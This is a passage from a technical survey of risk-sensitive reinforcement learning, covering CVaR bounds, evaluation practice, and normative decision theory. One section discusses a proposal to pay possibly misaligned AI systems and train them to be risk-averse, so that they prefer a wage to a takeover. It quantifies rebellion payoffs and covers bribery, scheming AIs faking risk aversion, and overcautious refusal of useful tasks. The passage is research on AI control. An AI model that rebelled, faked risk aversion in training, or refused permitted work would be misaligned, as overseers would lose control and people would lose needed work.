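Here Ĉ(α − ε) is the sample's CVaR at the stricter level α − ε, and a is the lowest possible return. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample probably understates the chance of a return below any given value by at most ε, and the bound covers the worst case, in which all of this missing probability belongs at a.

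Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and the sample quantiles rise evenly from 30 to 50 over the worst 5% of episodes. The estimated CVaR at level 0.05 is then 40. The table compares 95% lower bounds on CVaR with an older bound (Brown, 2007), which subtracts √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)) times the range of returns from the estimate.

| Episodes | Weight on the lowest possible return | Lower bound | Brown's lower bound |
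|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77% | 7.3 | Below 0 |
| 10,000 | 24% | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 36.2 | 33.6 |

With fewer than 600 episodes, ε exceeds α and the bound is the lowest possible return. Picking the best of 20 saved versions of an agent on the same episodes also weakens the bound, because the tester has to divide δ by 20. With 1,000 episodes, this raises ε to 0.055, again above α. It is better to choose the version on one batch of episodes and test it on another.

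The same formula applies when the simulator differs from the real environment, where ε is the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distribution functions. In the example, a gap of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed CVaR from 40 to 30.4, even with unlimited simulated episodes. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses such bounds to evaluate policies for agents that observe only part of the environment's state.

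The bound is loose because it allows the same error ε at every return. With 1,000 episodes, it allows for 3.9% of all returns to be worse than the worst one observed, but if that many were worse, the chance of observing none of them would be less than 10⁻¹⁶. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which is better at detecting errors in the tails. It bounds the whole distribution function once, which gives valid bounds for every distorted expectation at the same time, so a tester can compare several distortion functions without lowering δ.

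Even these bounds are cautious. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) used 200 test cases to tune image and text classifiers so that the CVaR of their losses stayed below a limit. With the Berk–Jones bound, the classifiers met the limit in all 1,000 repetitions but were far more conservative than necessary. Classifiers tuned using a normal approximation met it only about 84% of the time, below the target rate.

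Their own method uses the fact that n observed losses divide the range into n + 1 intervals, and every way of allocating m new losses to these intervals is equally likely. It samples many allocations at random, assigns each new loss the highest value in its interval, and calculates the resulting risk. On an image-labelling task, this reduced the average gap between the actual CVaR and the limit from 0.325 to 0.082, and the classifier met the limit 96% of the time. The guarantee covers the next m cases, not the long-run distribution. The method needs only independent cases and a bounded loss, so it should also work for an agent's episodes. The same fact about intervals implies that after 1,000 test episodes, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will include one worse than any so far.

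If returns have no lower limit, the tester must make assumptions about how quickly the lower tail decays. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers this case.

### Calibration of the learned quantiles

Fresh returns also show whether the critic is accurate. About 50 of 1,000 returns should fall below the 0.05-quantile that the critic predicts at the start of the episode, and any number from 36 to 64 is consistent with chance. If 90 returns fall below it, the critic underestimates the risk. The tester should repeat this check for different groups of states, because errors can cancel. If no returns fall below the predicted quantile in half of the states and 10% do in the other half, the overall share is still 5%. The count doesn't measure how far below the quantile returns fall, so the tester should also compare the average return in the tail with the critic's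 prediction.

Some of the error comes from the finite number of quantiles. Expressed in terms of single rewards, the bound of Marthe and colleagues from the first section limits this error in a distorted expectation to

L × H² × Δ_R / (2N)

where L is the steepest slope of g, H is the number of steps, Δ_R is the range of a single reward and N is the number of quantiles. In their 70-step test with 1,000 quantiles, each step paid 0 or 1 with equal probability. For CVaR at level 0.1, the bound is therefore 10 × 4,900 × 1/2,000 = 24.5. Possible returns range from 0 to 70, and the true CVaR is only about 28, so an error of that size would make the estimate worthless.

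Marthe and colleagues measured errors much smaller than the bound, which they divided by five to plot it next to the measured errors. Both grew with the square of the horizon. The bound assumes that every step adds the largest possible error and that all of this error falls where g is steepest. They found that each inequality in their proof can be exact in some process, but they found no process in which all are exact at once. The bound is therefore more useful for working out how the number of quantiles should scale with the horizon than for predicting the error. Doubling the horizon requires four times as many quantiles for the same guarantee. The bound also leaves out training error, which the calibration check includes.

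### Inferring the distortion from choices

A tester without access to the agent's code can try to infer its distortion function from its choices. The method that Liu and colleagues developed for investors and other users works as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of candidate distortion functions, all equally probable.
2. In each round, it takes the two most probable candidates and asks the user to choose between two gambles that these candidates rank differently. In a small share of rounds (1% in the experiments), it picks the two candidates at random.
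3. It raises the probability of every candidate that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the others.

They prove that a separating question exists for any two different distortion functions. To find the best one, they calculate the loss under each function from making the choice that is best under the other, and look for the question with the largest product of the two losses. For example, the earlier action with outcomes −100, 10 and 60 is worth −1.7 under CVaR at level 0.47 and −5.7 under the worst of three draws. If the alternative is a sure −5, the product is 3.3 × 0.7 ≈ 2.3. A sure −3.7 is a better alternative because the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

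People answer inconsistently when they are tired or nearly indifferent, so the method gives each answer little weight. A candidate gets a likelihood of 0.55 if it predicted the answer and 0.45 if it did not, which changes the odds between two candidates by a factor of 1.22. If the user picks the preferred option 60% of the time, 100 questions that separate the two candidates typically raise the odds in favour of the right one to about 55 to 1. At 90% consistency, 25 questions are enough to reach the same odds.

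Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, using 19 candidates that included CVaRs, quantiles and measures of spread. They built the gambles from the price histories of 100 US stocks. The method identified the right candidate after about 100 rounds, even when users were only 60% consistent.

Their convergence theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale. Its error bound accounts only for progress from randomly chosen pairs, and at 60% consistency it becomes informative only after more than three trillion rounds. The evidence that the method is fast comes from the simulations.

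The method can also give a wrong objective a probability approaching 1. This happened with CVaR at level 0.1 when the true objective, CVaR at level 0.05, was not on the list of candidates. A high probability therefore means only that a candidate fits better than the others on the list. The tester should hold back some questions and check that the winning candidate predicts the answers to them.

The list of candidates for testing a trained agent should include the intended g, its inverse, the version counted from the best outcome, the identity, and the same family at nearby levels, so that common coding errors have a matching candidate. Most agents cannot answer abstract questions about gambles, so the tester has to build the choices into the environment, for example as a short risky route and a long safe one. The method assumes that the preferred option is the more likely choice in every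 question, but a network may misjudge the same gamble every time, so varying the gambles is better than repeating them.

A tester cannot use one-step choices to tell static, nested and greedy agents apart. The tester can instead offer the same choice after a good start and after a bad one. A greedy or nested agent that judges only future rewards makes the same choice both times, but a static agent, which optimises the whole episode, may gamble in one case and play safe in the other.

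### What to report

Readers need the mean return alongside CVaR, because an agent that refuses to do anything risky may achieve a good CVaR while being useless. They also need the results of simple alternatives, since dividing the money equally beat every trained agent on CVaR in the offline investment test described earlier. Finally, readers need results from several training runs, because extra episodes from one run do not show how much the outcome of training varies.

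| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Random variable | Whole return, single rewards or a separate cost; the discount factor; whether the tail pools different starting states |
| Distortion function | The formula for g, its parameters, and whether it accumulates probability from the worst outcome or the best |
| Level | The share of outcomes in the tail, since some papers write 0.95 for the worst 5% |
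| Treatment of time | Static, nested or greedy, and what the agent remembers about past rewards |
| Precision | The number of fresh episodes and training runs, a confidence bound for the tail, and the lowest possible return it assumes |
| Baselines | The same algorithm trained for the mean, agents trained at nearby risk levels, and a simple fixed policy |
| Results | Mean and distorted return for every agent, all measured with the same g |

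## Effects on safety-relevant behaviour

In recent experiments, distorted objectives improved a simulated robot's worst results, and a related method made a language model's answers less harmful. These methods protect only against harms that the reward or cost signal records, and they sometimes lower average performance. A newer proposal is to make AI systems risk-averse about their own money and computing power, so that a system with bad goals would prefer working for a wage to attempting a rebellion.

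### Robots

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Toyota robot, a wheeled base with an arm, to steer around obstacles and to pick up a cube. The critic learns 200 undistorted quantiles of the remaining return, and the policy update uses their distorted average. As in greedy selection, the distortion is applied afresh in each state. The policy takes the risk parameter as an input, so an operator can change how cautious the robot is while it is running. A second network then learned to imitate this policy using a depth camera instead of the simulator's exact map of the surroundings.

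In the clearest test, which ran for 800 episodes, the cube was near the edge of the robot's reach. Cautious settings of the Wang transform gave a better CVaR at level 0.2. Bold settings gave a higher but more variable average return because the robot tried to grasp the cube sooner, which left more time to collect reward but sometimes led to a poor grip. Across more varied tasks, success rates were close to those of risk-neutral policies. Groom and colleagues suggest that competing reward terms can hide the effect of caution.

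More caution did not always make the robot safer. Training with CVaR failed on the cube task. CVaR policies became much worse at levels below 0.05, where the distorted value depends on fewer than ten of the 200 quantiles. The Wang policies also showed weaker risk-aware behaviour at the most extreme settings used in training. These results, like the driving results described earlier, come from simulation.

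### Language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using scores from a reward model. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues adapted CVaR to this method, so that training concentrates on the lowest-scoring answers. That approach fixes the CVaR level during training, as Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on risk-conditioned fine-tuning. Their model takes the level as an input, so a developer can choose it for each use, including levels that did not occur in training. For example, a developer can accept a lower average score for medical questions without also accepting it for casual conversation. Zollo and colleagues (2024) leave the model unchanged and select prompts with a low statistical upper bound on the risk.

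*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that uses a separate cost model to score harmfulness. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, limits only the average cost, while RAD compares the whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. It adds up the gaps at the quantile levels where the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to reach a set minimum. The designer can give some levels more weight, which connects RAD to spectral risk measures. In the paper's tests, models trained with RAD gave less harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and their helpfulness remained competitive.

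However, the constraint counts improvements without subtracting deterioration elsewhere. Suppose the reference model's answers have a cost of 2 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest, while the new model's costs are 0 and 40. Only the improvement in the 90% counts, so the total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The new model therefore meets any minimum up to 1.8, although its average cost has risen from 2.8 to 4. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would reduce the total to zero. Chittepu and colleagues note that a positive total does not prove that the new model is better at every level, so a developer should also compare the two models' tail costs.

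### Unrecorded harms and inaction

Risk aversion can make an agent more harmful when the reward omits some of the harm it causes. Suppose action A always returns 9 but sometimes causes serious damage that is not reflected in the reward, while action B returns 5 or 15 with equal probability and causes no damage. A risk-neutral agent picks B for its mean of 10, but an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 picks A, because B's CVaR is only 5. A coherent distortion offers some protection against wrong probabilities, as discussed earlier, but not against harm that is missing from the return.

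Groom and colleagues penalise their robot if its base hits something or if it drops the cube. If the table also held a glass, knocking it over with the arm would carry no penalty by itself, so the robot would not learn to avoid this under any risk setting.

A cautious agent can also avoid recorded harm by doing nothing. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, while refusing it gives 0. The task's mean reward is 8.5, but its CVaR at level α is 10 − 1.5/α for α above 0.05. This is negative when α is below 0.15, so an agent with a stricter level than that always refuses. If refusing does harm equivalent to a reward of −5, because somebody needed the task done, the reward should include that harm, and the agent then accepts the task at any level above 0.1.

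A language model that refuses every request could have an excellent cost distribution, and only the separate reward for helpfulness discourages blanket refusal. In the navigation task, Groom and colleagues penalise the robot for every time step. If it crashes, they also add the penalties for the remaining steps, so it cannot avoid them by ending the episode early.

### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

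*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes that developers pay AI systems and train them to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. The proposal addresses misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and may have little to lose by rebelling. If training fails to give a system the right goals, the system may still prefer a likely wage to an uncertain takeover.

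They recommend the exponential utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−βw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. (They write α for β.) This is the utility behind the entropic risk measure, and economists say that it has constant absolute risk aversion. With β = 0.01, the AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves it with nothing if it fails. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that the developer will pay as promised. However much a successful rebellion brings, its utility cannot exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The AI therefore cooperates for a payment x if

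0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 100 × ln(51), or about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

With linear utility, a distortion makes much less difference. If a successful rebellion brings W, the AI values rebelling at r(0.5) × W and the offer of a payment x at r(0.51) × x. With r(p) = p², the AI prefers the offer only if x exceeds (0.25/0.2601) × W, or about 96% of W.

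| Attitude to risk | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 96% |
| Linear utility, CVaR at level 0.6 | 91% |
| Linear utility, CVaR at level 0.5 | Any positive amount |
| Linear utility, CVaR at level 0.4 | None is enough, because the AI is indifferent |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | About $394 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01, with r(p) = p² | About $325 |

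CVaR at level α gives no weight to a gain whose probability is 1 − α or less. When α is above 0.49 and at most 0.5, a 50% chance of the universe is therefore worth nothing, while a 51% chance of a dollar is worth something. Below this range both are worth nothing, and above it the payment again depends on W. If the AI were 99% sure of payment, the range would widen to all α above 0.01 and at most 0.5. The developer would still have to know roughly how likely the AI thinks a rebellion is to succeed.

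The last row of the table shows that the payment can be small under a distortion if the utility function is bounded. The payment is small mainly because utility is bounded, and the distortion lowers it only slightly.

### The case for exponential utility

In an appendix, Thornley and MacAskill give four reasons for preferring exponential utility to other kinds of risk aversion, including rank-dependent utility. The first is that exponential utility is bounded above. As the table shows, this reason counts against distortions with linear utility but not against rank-dependent utility in general.

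The second reason is that an AI with exponential utility does not become more willing to take risks as it grows richer. A distorted expectation with linear utility shares this property, but its choices can depend on separate gambles the AI faces, while choices under exponential utility do not. For example, under r(p) = p², the AI prefers a sure 0 to an even gamble between −100 and 200. If an independent coin flip will also win or lose it 1,000, the sure 0 leads to a total worth −500 and the gamble to one worth −487.5, so the AI now gambles.

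Third, this independence makes it easy for trainers to reward the right choices, because they do not need to know what the AI owns or expects to receive. With a distorted expectation, they would need to know which other risks the AI thinks it faces.

The fourth reason is stability under reflection. Exponential utility satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, so the usual schemes for extracting money from inconsistent preferences don't work on the AI. Thornley and MacAskill note that rank-dependent utility violates these axioms. An exponential agent that rejects a gamble once also rejects it when it is repeated. With β = 0.01, the gamble above is worth −35.5 once and −355 ten times. Under r(p) = p², one such gamble is worth −25 and two are worth −12.5, but three are worth about 9, so an agent that expects many similar choices may start taking risks. Many copies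 of an AI could reason in the same way.

### Too little and too much caution

The proposal allows a wide range of risk aversion. Setting β to one millionth makes the AI nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 and raises the payment in the example to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. This may be affordable for a very capable system.

With a high β, the AI's choices depend mainly on the chance of getting some money and hardly at all on the amount. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. At β = 0.01 the AI cooperates, but above about 0.072 it steals.

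Exponential utility is also unbounded below, which can make the AI refuse useful work. In another of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, the AI wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. With β = 0.01, it gives up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. CVaR at level 0.05 multiplies that probability by at most 20, so an AI using it would accept the risk for a single blue paperclip. Distortions with a finite slope are less prone to this problem. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining their utility function with the goal of maximising welfare, and recommend aiming for systems that follow instructions within set limits.

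An AI that is cautious with its own resources may not be cautious with other people's. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge fund trader, whose bonus can encourage nearly risk-neutral decisions about the fund's money.

### Objections and replies

No payment works once the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the developer is to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this is true of extremely powerful systems. They hope developers can first buy safety research from less powerful systems and use it to align later ones.

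An outsider might also try to bribe the AI. But if the AI thinks the outsider's promise has at most a 50% chance of being kept and the developer's has a 51% chance, the outsider cannot win by offering more than the developer's $394. The defence therefore depends on the developer being more trustworthy than anyone else who can reach the AI.

A cautious AI might rebel to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening. A successful rebellion would prevent it, so rebelling lowers the chance to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of the cases where the catastrophe happens, the AI has $394 to soften the damage. With β = 0.01 and a severe catastrophe, a softened catastrophe counts about a fiftieth as much as a full one. Cooperating is then equivalent to a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe, which is slightly better than the 10% chance from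 rebelling. This argument works only if money can soften the catastrophe.

Some critics doubt that payment would buy good work on problems whose solutions are hard to check. An AI paid for a convincing safety plan has a reason to make the plan convincing even if it is unsound. The proposed answer is to pay a wage for good conduct whether or not the developers adopt the plan, and to add a bonus once they can judge it. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633 at a 10% discount rate. This still requires people to survive a bad plan and eventually recognise a good one.

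Another objection is that a failed takeover by a risk-neutral AI would be much clearer evidence of danger than an AI accepting a deal. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-neutral AI will attempt a takeover only if it has a real chance of success, so waiting for an attempt is dangerous. Critics also worry that a scheming AI might only pretend to be risk-averse during training, or become too cautious to accept any deal. Thornley and MacAskill expect AI systems to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they are able to scheme. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

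One proposed training method pays the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, with each payment just large enough to raise the AI's utility in proportion to the reward. With β = 0.01 and a utility gain of 0.1 per unit of reward, the first three units earn it $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35. A policy that maximises expected reward then also maximises the expected utility of the payments. But because both objectives favour the same behaviour throughout training, a developer cannot tell from that behaviour whether the AI has learned to value money in this way or only to do the task.

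### From small stakes to large ones

Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, so the proposal depends on risk aversion carrying over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then offered it imaginary gambles with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

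| Training method | Chose the safe option at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of the right choice | About 70% |
| Worked examples, some with equally good options | About 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

Risk aversion clearly carried over, but even with the best methods, the model failed to make the safe choice about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Similar effects appeared in four other models. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* also reports that the training did not significantly reduce general ability. Risk aversion partly carried over to gambles with computing time, human lives and a user's money.

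A model may be able to pass the high-stakes tests by always minimising the chance of the worst outcome. In one item, the model has $70,000 and chooses between a gamble with a 14% chance of losing it all and one with a 22% chance but a much larger possible gain. At β = 0.01, ruin is so bad that only its probability matters, so the rule gives the correct answer. The rule would also favour cooperation in the rebellion example, but an AI that followed it for small amounts would steal the $10.

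The benchmark includes a separate test for excessive caution. On the test's first item, however, risk-neutral and overly cautious agents would choose the same option, so a wrong answer does not show which of the two the model is.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements about money and risk that included the exponential utility function. One copy of a model answered open-ended questions without access to the constitution, while a second copy with access provided the training signal. The 960 training questions covered subjects such as personal finance and research budgets, and excluded the benchmark's menus of numerical gambles.

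On the benchmark's standard money gambles, the character-trained models were competitive with models trained directly on that format. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by describing probabilities in words or asking the model to act through a software tool. For two Qwen models, the best character-trained version made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the benchmark-trained models. When there was no fixed menu of options, the benchmark-trained models often repeated their training template and bet the whole budget.

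The evidence for character training is more mixed than these scores suggest. The scores come from the best of twelve versions, and the Qwen models generally learned the constitution much less well than two Gemma models did. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well as character training or better in the new formats. The larger Gemma model also answered items close to the point of indifference without doing the calculation, and it was too cautious on every one of them.

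Statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. General ability and power-seeking changed little.

In all four models, however, character training increased the preference for immediate reward. This could make a misaligned system less likely to pursue long-term plans, but it could also make delayed payments less attractive. If an AI discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the payment promised after five years would have to rise from $633 to nearly $3,000. Both studies used imaginary money and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they give little evidence about how a far more capable system would behave with real resources and a real chance to seize more.

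## Comparison with normative theories of risk

Economists and philosophers developed rank-dependent theories to explain how people choose under risk, or to argue about how a rational person may choose. Designers of reinforcement learning agents use the same mathematics to produce useful behaviour. Some of the classic arguments about rationality apply directly to these agents, while others become questions about memory and computation.

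### Reward in place of utility

The table compares a distorted expected return with four of these theories: the rank-dependent utility of Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982), the linear-utility version in Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), the 1992 version of prospect theory, and Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (2013).

| Theory | Value of an outcome | Probabilities | Purpose |
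|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | Any increasing utility function | Given | Mainly descriptive |
| Dual theory | Linear in money | Given | Alternative to expected utility |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Gains and losses from a reference point | Given, with separate weights for gains and losses | Descriptive |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Any utility function | The agent's own degrees of belief | Normative |
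| Distorted expected return | Sum of rewards | The learned return distribution | Design |

A distorted expected return is the dual theory's objective with return in place of money. If the rewards already express how much each outcome matters, it is also a risk-weighted expected utility. The formula is the same in both cases, so the designer has to know whether the rewards measure utility. If they are in dollars and the second million matters less than the first, the objective lacks the utility function needed to reflect that difference.

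The opposite mistake is to count caution twice. Suppose a crash does damage of 100 and happens in 1% of episodes, so the expected damage is 1. A designer sets the penalty at 300 out of caution and also uses the squared risk function, which raises the weight on the crash from 1% to 1.99%. The crash then lowers the agent's objective by about 6 rather than 1.

A clear advantage of linear utility is that an agent can refuse small bets without having to refuse very favorable large ones. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about agents whose caution comes entirely from a concave utility function. If such an agent turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. An agent with linear utility and r(0.5) = 0.47 also turns down the small bet, but accepts the large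 one once the prize exceeds about $1,128. This proportional caution seems more sensible for ordinary tasks, but Thornley and MacAskill want an AI that might rebel to refuse enormous gambles however large the prize.

### Two kinds of independence

Expected utility theory has four axioms: the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are transitive, continuous in the probabilities, and satisfy independence. Yaari keeps the first three but applies independence to mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. In terms of quantile functions, if the agent prefers X to Y, it must still prefer X when the quantile function of each is averaged with that of the same third gamble.

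Dabney and colleagues set out both axioms and call utilities and distortions "fundamentally equivalent" approaches to risk. They add that the two functions are inverses of each other. This is correct for gambles that share the same two outcomes. On gambles between −100 and 200, the utility √(z + 100), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the inverse of r(p) = p², which is why both valued the even gamble in the first section at −25. With other outcomes the two agents make different choices:

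| Choice | Squared risk function | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| A sure −20, or evenly −100 or 200 | **−20** against −25 | **8.94** against 8.66 |
| The same, after mixing each with an equal chance of 200 | 35 against **68.75** | **13.13** against 12.99 |
| The same, after averaging the payments with those of a gamble on 0 or 100 | **2.5** against 0 | 10.66 against **11.44** |

Both agents initially prefer the sure −20. Mixing probabilities reverses the preference of the agent with the distortion (first column), which cannot happen under expected utility. Mixing payments reverses the preference of the agent with the utility function (second column), which cannot happen under a distorted expectation. The equivalence between the two theories is a symmetry in which outcomes and probabilities swap roles, so a designer cannot replace a distortion with a utility function and expect the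 same behaviour.

An agent with both a curved utility function and a distortion generally violates both kinds of independence. It still satisfies a weaker version, restricted to gambles that rank the possible events in the same order. Buchak illustrates the restriction with a coin. In the example, the agent is willing to give up $20 on tails for $10 more on heads as long as heads is the worse side:

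- $10 on heads and $150 on tails is as good as $0 and $170.
- $110 on heads and $150 on tails is as good as $100 and $170.
- $10 on heads and $50 on tails is as good as $0 and $70.
- $110 on heads and $50 on tails is worse than $100 and $70.

Linear utility with r(0.5) = 1/3 produces these preferences. In the last pair, heads gives the better outcome, so an extra $10 on heads counts half as much as before. Expected utility theory rules this pattern out because it requires a trade to be equally good wherever it falls in the gamble.

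Buchak adds an axiom that the agent always prefers to have the better prize on the more likely event. This ensures that the agent's beliefs do not depend on the prizes, so the agent does not think heads less likely just because heads pays well. The robustness results for coherent measures fit a different interpretation, in which the same weights express pessimism about the probabilities. The two interpretations give identical values, so the choice between them depends only on the designer's reasons.

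(The original axioms for rank-dependent utility also needed a small repair, which Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, supplied.)

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against independence in 1953. People first choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. They then choose between a sure $1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the $5 million chance first and the sure million second. No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility, because in each pair the options differ only in replacing an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million.

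Here are the values for four agents with linear utility:

| Objective | 10% chance of $5 million | 11% chance of $1 million | Lottery with three outcomes | Sure $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $500,000 | $110,000 | $1,390,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Worst of two draws, r(p) = p² | $50,000 | $12,100 | $1,020,100 | $1,000,000 |
| Worst of three draws, r(p) = p³ | $5,000 | $1,331 | $974,299 | $1,000,000 |
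| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0 | 0 | $980,000 | $1,000,000 |

Only the worst of three draws gives the common pattern by itself. The squared risk function is not cautious enough to do so unless it is combined with, for example, a square-root utility for money.

CVaR never gives it, at any level and with any utility function. Buchak shows that the two choices together require

r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99)

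so the last percentage point before certainty must count for more than the eleventh. At levels up to 0.89, CVaR meets this condition but gives both long shots no weight, so the agent is indifferent in the first choice. At levels between 0.89 and 0.9 it prefers the 11% chance. From 0.9 upwards r is a straight line over the relevant range, and the two sides of the condition are equal. An agent can therefore violate independence without showing the most famous violation of it, so the Allais choices are a poor test for CVaR.

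### Improvements that CVaR ignores

Suppose policies A and B both return −10 in the same worst tenth of cases, and otherwise A returns 5 and B returns 50. B is never worse and is usually much better, but both have a CVaR of −10 at level 0.1. CVaR satisfies weak stochastic dominance because it never ranks a policy above one that dominates it. It violates strict dominance, which requires ranking B above A.

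According to Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, Buchak requires the risk function r to satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, be continuous and be strictly increasing. CVaR fails only the last condition, because its r is 0 for every probability up to 1 − α. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that this condition matters to Buchak because choosing means to one's ends requires every possible improvement to count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. *Risk and Tradeoffs* requires only that r never decrease, so CVaR meets that definition but not the stricter one in Buchak's book.

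The Wang transform, the power family and CPW with c = 0.71 all meet the strict condition. CVaR meets it too if the designer mixes in a little of the mean. With 95% of the weight on CVaR and 5% on the mean, A is worth about −9.3 and B −7.3. The same mixture also helps policy gradient methods learn from successful episodes.

Easwaran constructs extremely cautious rules that still count improvements in outcomes other than the worst. They give the worst outcome infinite weight and every other outcome a positive finite weight, so the worst case always takes priority but better outcomes break ties.

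### The dynamic argument

Economists have long suspected that violating independence causes problems for agents who make decisions in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that such agents either are inconsistent over time or do not judge acts by their consequences alone.

Splitting the Allais lotteries into two steps illustrates the argument. With probability 0.89, the game ends after the first step with a fixed payment. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the fixed payment is 0, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million overall. If it is $1 million, the choice is between a sure $1 million and the lottery with three outcomes. An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected worst of three draws plans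 to gamble when the fixed payment is 0 and to play safe when it is $1 million.

However, the choice after the first step is the same in both games. An agent that considers only what can still happen values the gamble at about $3.76 million and takes it both times. In the second game, it ends up with a lottery it valued at $974,299 at the start, although it could have had $1 million.

The conflict depends on three assumptions:

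1. The agent's later choice depends only on what can still happen.
2. The agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start.
3. The agent cares only about the final outcomes and their overall probabilities, and not about the steps that lead to them.

An agent that satisfies all three in every possible game must satisfy independence.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on *Risk and Rationality* describes in general terms how a bookmaker could make money from this conflict. Suppose the plan to gamble in the second game comes with a $1,000 bonus if the game ends at the first step. The agent still prefers the sure million at the start, since the improved plan is worth only $975,268 to it. But once it sees the result of the first step, it prefers the plan to gamble, whatever the result, and will pay $500 to switch. It would have been $500 richer in every case if it had chosen that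 plan at the start.

Only a naive agent can be exploited this way. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch, so it will pay to avoid seeing the result before it chooses. In this example it would pay up to $24,732. But it too does worse in every case than if it had refused to pay and kept the sure million anyway.

### Three replies

Edward McClennen replied in a 1990 book that settling on the best plan gives an agent a reason to carry it out. Such a resolute agent keeps the sure million and pays the bookmaker nothing.

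Mark Machina rejected the first assumption in 1989. An agent that violates independence cares about how outcomes combine across the whole gamble, so it has no reason to ignore the risks it has already run. After the first step of the second game, Machina's agent still sees the remaining gamble as part of a lottery in which it had an 89% chance of $1 million, so it keeps to its plan without overriding any current preference.

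According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak answers that the bookmaker's two schemes assume incompatible models of choice. The first requires a naive agent, and Buchak considers naive choice a poor model. The second requires a sophisticated agent, but the better sequence is not really available to that agent. It can decide whether to pay and later which option to take, but it cannot choose the whole sequence at once.

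This may mean that the sophisticated agent is not irrational, but the agent has still paid the fee. A designer has more reason than a philosopher to care about the difference, because a designer can often build an agent that does choose whole sequences.

### Static, greedy and nested agents

The main kinds of risk-sensitive agent each give up a different assumption of the argument.

| Agent | Considers only what can still happen | Carries out the best initial plan | Cares only about final outcomes |
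|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or exponential utility, without discounting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Static distortion, with enough memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy distortion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nested distortion | Yes | Yes, by its own nested measure | No |

A static agent with a remaining threshold resembles Machina's agent, because it considers past rewards when evaluating each option. A static agent that stores its original plan and follows it is closer to McClennen's. The two can make identical choices, so the distinction concerns how they work internally.

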